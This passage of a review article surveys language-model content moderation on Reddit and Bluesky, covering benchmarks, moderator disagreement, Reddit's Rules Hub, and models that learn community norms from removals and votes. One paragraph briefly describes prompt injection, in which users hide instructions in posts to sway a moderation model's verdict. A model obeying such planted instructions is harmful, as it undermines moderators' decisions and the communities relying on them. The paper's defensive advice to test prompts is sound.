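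A model's score depends heavily on how common violations are. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 both reached an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, but on random posts they scored 0.60 and 0.41 respectively. Human reviewers judged 84% of the labelled posts unsafe, compared with 2.7% of the random ones. When violations are that rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, and 69% of GPT-5.6's flags on random posts were wrong. Violations make up 39% of NormVio and 50% of PluRule, so the proportion of correct flags would probably be much lower on ordinary Reddit traffic, where violations are rarer.

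### Showing a model past decisions

Written rules leave out a lot, so a model might learn more from how moderators handled similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla tested this on PluRule with two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, they retrieved up to five of the most similar past comments from the same subreddit and showed the model how moderators had treated them. The model still had the full list of rules to choose from.

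The past decisions raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1% in the six largest communities, and from 48.4% to 53.6% on the full test set. The smaller gain on the full set is unsurprising, because about 40% of the test pairs come from subreddits with no other pair in the benchmark, so they have no past decisions to retrieve. Laya's accuracy changed little, falling by 1.4 points in the large communities and rising by 1.4 on the full test set.

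Past decisions seem to have helped Jev with both local standards and local labels. In the six large communities, its accuracy at deciding whether a comment broke any rule rose from 64.4% to 71.1%, which accounts for a little over half of its 12.4-point gain. The rest came from more often naming the rule that the moderator had cited. The first improvement would be useful even to a moderator who did not care which rule the model named.

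A model with higher accuracy on PluRule is not always more useful. In another version of the test, Jev was given only the past decisions and could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule that moderators had cited in those decisions. Its accuracy on the full test set was 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's, but it picked the right rule for only 26.5% of violations. It scored well because it answered "No rules broken" more often, which is correct for half of the comments.

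Two other studies support the use of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.59 on random Bluesky posts when given examples of earlier decisions and 0.60 when given the written policy, though using examples took about three times as much time and money. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that retrieves similar cases and decides by a vote among them. On comments from three subreddits, 87% to 90% of its flags were correct, compared with 65% to 71% for a model prompted with a few examples.

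### How far can the labels be trusted?

All the Reddit benchmarks treat a moderator's decision as the right answer, but moderators sometimes overrule each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 subreddits with public moderation logs. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions. These subreddits chose to publish their logs and are mostly political or controversial, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

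Many disputes start when a bot removes too much. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95% of the time, and human moderators usually restored it. In one case, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". It is unclear how many disputes involve bots, because Alipour and colleagues give inconsistent figures of 46% and 87%. These errors should affect PluRule less, because its researchers filtered out replies from accounts whose names suggested a bot.

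Disagreement between people is harder to remove from a dataset. Trolling made up about 10% of the disputed cases with a usable stated reason and 5% of the undisputed ones, perhaps because trolling depends on the user's intent. When one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had on average 51 days more experience. The researchers treated the last action as correct, but a dataset that recorded only the first would have the opposite label for these cases.

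To see whether disputed cases are harder for language models, the researchers gave six models a comment and its subreddit's name, description and rules, then asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 where human moderators had disagreed. Random guessing would score about 0.50, since the test contained equal numbers of approvals and removals.

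Disagreement can explain only part of the models' difficulty, because even the score of 0.61 on undisputed cases is poor. Llama 70B also scored 0.51 on undisputed cases that involved a bot. Some decisions may be impossible to predict from the comment, since almost 40% of the logged comments were there because moderators had put the whole thread under review.

To check PluRule's labels, three of Kachwala and colleagues read 100 moderator comments and worked out which rule each one cited. The automated labels matched their answers 96% of the time. This shows that the labels reliably identify the rule a moderator cited, but not whether another moderator would have made the same decision. On Twitch, Moon and colleagues' three annotators chose exactly the same rules for only 41% of comments, even with the chat history. There is no comparable human score for PluRule's multiple-choice questions,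 so it is unknown how far GPT-5.2's 57.7% falls short of what an experienced moderator would score.

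## What does the work imply for moderation and for fitting AI to local norms?

Park and colleagues suggested that a detector could help moderators find likely violations sooner when there are more comments than they have time to read. The text-based model could also identify for users which rule they had broken. Park and colleagues hoped this would improve relations between moderators and members. They also argued against holding every community to one standard, because communities write and interpret their rules differently.

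The researchers did not test their approach with moderators. Their experiments measure how well a model's predictions match past removals, and do not show whether a tool would save moderators time or whether users would accept its explanations. The paper also does not discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want. The link between community norms and alignment comes mainly from later work, some of it by the same researchers.

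### Reddit's Rules Hub

In August 2026 Reddit announced a tool close to what the 2021 paper had proposed. Rules Hub uses large language models to judge posts and comments by the intent of a community's rules instead of by keywords, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Moderators still write the rules and choose which ones the tool enforces. According to Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, they can send content that triggers a rule to a review queue, filter it or remove it. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and Android Authority reports that they can check logs to see why the tool acted.

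Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities, under 1% of the total, and in August it opened the tool to all newly created communities. Rules Hub and two other systems are eventually supposed to take over enforcement from AutoModerator, whose other functions will stay. Reddit said it would not change a community's existing enforcement until it had tested the replacements with moderators.

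Some moderators doubt that Rules Hub is ready. Ray and Scott's newsletter *Reddit mods* quotes one who found that it could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. The newsletter also reports that Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. The moderator's complaint is a single second-hand account, and it is unclear which rules they meant. Some rules, such as a limit on how often a user may post, would be hard to enforce from a comment's text alone.

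The choice between a review queue and automatic removal matters a great deal if the model raises many false alarms. Kim and colleagues estimate that moderators typically remove about 5% of Reddit comments. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 28% of harmless comments, as GPT-5.2 did on the PluRule benchmark. Among 1,000 comments, it would flag 266 of the 950 harmless ones. Even if it caught all 50 violations, only 16% of its flags would be correct. Moderators could review those flags in a queue, which would take time, but automatic removal would take down all 266 harmless comments. PluRule's harmless comments are harder to judge than most, so a tool should do better on ordinary traffic. Testing a rule on older posts would also give moderators some warning of false alarms.

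### Are the written rules enough?

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, July 2026) argues that a written policy alone is a poor basis for automated moderation. The paper draws on earlier research, reports no experiment, and does not examine Rules Hub. It concerns "policy-as-prompt" moderation, in which a general-purpose language model receives the policy as an instruction and applies it to each post. This approach is attractive because moderators can change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining a model.

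One technical objection is that instructions from the company that built a language model take priority over those from the company's customers. A moderator who seems to be writing a firm rule is therefore adding one instruction to a set that someone else controls. Users can also hide instructions in a post to influence the model's verdict, which is known as prompt injection. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how a prompt changes the model's decisions, for example by checking whether small changes in wording alter them.

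Their other objection concerns how communities govern themselves. Moderators learn about their community by applying its rules and arguing over difficult cases, which helps them revise the rules. They may lose that knowledge if a model takes over this work. They may also start writing rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that users can't get around it. Because a language model cannot take responsibility for a removal, the researchers conclude that it should only assist human decisions, and that users should be able to contest those decisions.

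The technical objection is sound, though human moderators sometimes overrule each other too. Nobody has yet tested the predicted loss of expertise, but researchers could do so by comparing how communities revise their rules before and after adopting Rules Hub.

Kim's group tested whether a subreddit's written rules help ChatGPT predict removals. Its average F1 was 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when the official rules were added. The rules helped in some communities with unusual standards. On r/fantasyfootball, for example, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.48, but a BERT model trained on that subreddit's past removals reached 0.82.

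The comparison has two flaws. The prompt with the rules asked whether a text was prohibited, while the one without them asked whether moderators would delete it, so the prompts differed in more than the rules. The comments also date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers collected the rules through Reddit's API, so the rules may be years newer. The small drop in the average therefore doesn't show that written rules are useless. But the large gap on r/fantasyfootball suggests that past removals contain a good deal of information that the rules leave out.

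### Finding the criteria behind removals

To make these unwritten criteria visible, Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each subreddit. During training, a program splits each comment into two pieces at random, and BERT scores each piece separately. The classifier adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability that moderators removed the comment. This trains BERT to score fragments, so the researchers can enter a single word or phrase and get a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it suggests removal.

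The researchers used the classifiers for different subreddits to score a shared vocabulary of phrases up to nine words long. "Russian" averaged 0.56 but reached 0.96 on r/politics, where users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. r/fantasyfootball bans threads about a user's own team, and "thinking about starting" scored high there, probably because people use it to ask about their teams. On r/Games, the names of some games and companies scored high. The researchers read the removed comments and found that many criticised game companies, which the usual rules about civility or low-quality posts do not clearly forbid.

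These scores suggest what moderators object to, but some are misleading. The word "mod" (short for moderator) had an average score of 0.68. To test whether the classifiers recognised attacks on moderators or just the word, the researchers used language models to write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticism. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50.

The same pattern appears in the removals. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained "mod". The 90% figure overstates the real removal rate, because half of all comments in the dataset are removed ones. If moderators remove 5% of all comments, a 90% share in the dataset corresponds to a real removal rate of about 32%, which is still more than six times the average.

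### What do communities welcome?

Removals show only what moderators reject, so researchers have used votes to study what members like. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose authors also include Jurgens and Tsvetkov, adapts the return potential model that Jay Jackson proposed in 1966. The model describes a norm as a curve that relates the amount of a behaviour to how much others approve of it. The curve peaks at the ideal amount. For instance, a community might reward a little sarcasm but punish a lot of it.

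ValueScope estimates such a curve in four steps:

1. **Rate the comment.** GPT-4 compares pairs of comments and picks the more formal one, for example. A smaller model learns from these choices, and a comment's score reflects how often it would win such comparisons.
2. **Rewrite it.** The language model Llama 3 writes five versions that differ in formality but keep the content. In the paper's example, "ty!" has a formality of 0.2 and "thank you" has 0.4.
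3. **Predict the reaction.** Another model, trained on real votes, estimates each version's upvotes minus downvotes from the text, the post's title and the time. It gives "ty!" a 2 and "thank you" a 5.
4. **Plot the results.** Here an increase of 0.2 in formality goes with a gain of three votes. Averages over many comments form the curve.

Formal comments may also be better informed or more polite, so comparing a comment with its rewritten version helps separate formality from those other qualities.

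The researchers applied the method to 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, and measured politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. They found that even closely related communities differ. For example, r/askscience favours very supportive comments much more strongly than its spin-off r/shittyaskscience does.

The ratings agreed reasonably well with human judgements, with average F1 scores between 74 and 83. The predicted reactions are harder to trust, because no member of r/askscience voted on the rewritten comments. The curve shows one model's predictions of how people would react to text that another model wrote. Park, Li and colleagues mainly want to measure norms, though they briefly mention that this could help with alignment.

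Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether models can recognise what a community values in real comments. Their benchmark has 75,000 comments posted in 15 subreddits in 2016 and 2017. Half were above the 95th percentile for votes in their subreddit, and half were below the 70th. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random comment from the higher-voted half above a random one from the lower-voted half, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

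| Model | Information about context | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity as a sign of value | None | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | None | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Community description and parent comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | None | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | Community description and parent comment | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, one model for all communities | None | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, one model per community | None | 0.74 |

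Small models trained on votes beat a much larger model that had only instructions. The toxicity result means that politeness filters don't help find comments people like. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, funny or casually profane comments that members had upvoted. On expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes favoured comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

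Part of the gap between GPT-4o and ModernBERT may come from how they were tested. GPT-4o apparently gave only yes-or-no answers, while ModernBERT gave probabilities. Yes-or-no answers produce many ties, which usually lowers AUROC. Gemma also gave only a label, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4o with Gemma, which scored higher.

The headline finding that models given a basic prompt miss over 80% of valued comments has a similar weakness. That prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by votes, but half the test comments were. A model that assumed only 5% of them qualified would answer "no" nearly every time. The GPT models in the study were also well behind the best available by late 2026.

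Goyal and colleagues conclude that a single model cannot capture what every community values. Their results support this only weakly, since the shared ModernBERT scored almost as well as the separate models. But each separate model trained on about a fifteenth of the data, so local examples may be especially informative.

Unlike Park's group in 2021, they explicitly connect their work to AI alignment. They suggest using a detector of community approval as a reward model, which scores an AI system's candidate answers so that training can favour the better ones. An assistant trained this way might answer carefully on r/AskHistorians but make a joke on a gaming forum.

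### Whose norms should a model follow?

People join communities for different purposes, so behaviour that is rude in one may be welcome in another. In Kim's results, phrases typical of intrusive advice pointed to removal in most subreddits, but much less so in one of the six the researchers compared closely. The researchers suspect that advice forums tolerate such language because members come there to be told what to do. Applying a single standard to every subreddit would interfere with that kind of advice.

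But a model can only learn a community's norms from a record of them, and each record reflects particular people. Removals reflect the judgement of moderators, whom members may not have chosen. Some communities may have good reasons to keep complaints about moderation out of public threads, but, as the results for "mod" illustrate, a model that matched past removals perfectly would also help moderators silence their critics. Votes come from a wider group, though a majority can use them to bury unpopular views, and early or prominent comments collect more of them. Goyal and colleagues warn that ranking comments by predicted approval could create echo chambers or entrench a community's existing biases.

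Researchers can also measure what members think of how their community is run. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that members' views of governance improved immediately after moderators added a rule, but the effect faded after six months. A moderation tool could closely match past removals and still make these views worse, so a trial should measure both accuracy and members' views.

A harder problem arises when a community's members and moderators agree on something harmful. Kim and colleagues excluded three of the 100 subreddits in their source data because those subreddits no longer existed. One was r/Incels, a forum known for hostility towards women. A model trained on r/Incels while it was active would have learned to enforce that forum's norms.

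Reddit sets a minimum standard through a sitewide policy that its staff enforce in every community. A community that repeatedly breaks the policy risks restrictions or a ban, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*. This minimum can rule out threats and harassment, but it does little about a moderator who removes polite criticism. It also moves part of the dispute to the company, which sets the minimum.

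Human review is another common answer. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, see moderation as a joint process involving moderators, members, rules and technical systems, and argue that AI products should support human judgement. Reviewers can catch a model's misreadings, such as a joke mistaken for an insult. They are a weaker safeguard against bias when their own past decisions trained the model. In that case, an appeal to someone outside the moderation team would be more useful.

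Goyal and colleagues would also let users choose among ranking models for their own feeds. This could ease disagreements about taste, because two members could see the same comments in a different order. It would not settle disputes over removal, since a comment that a moderator takes down disappears for everyone.
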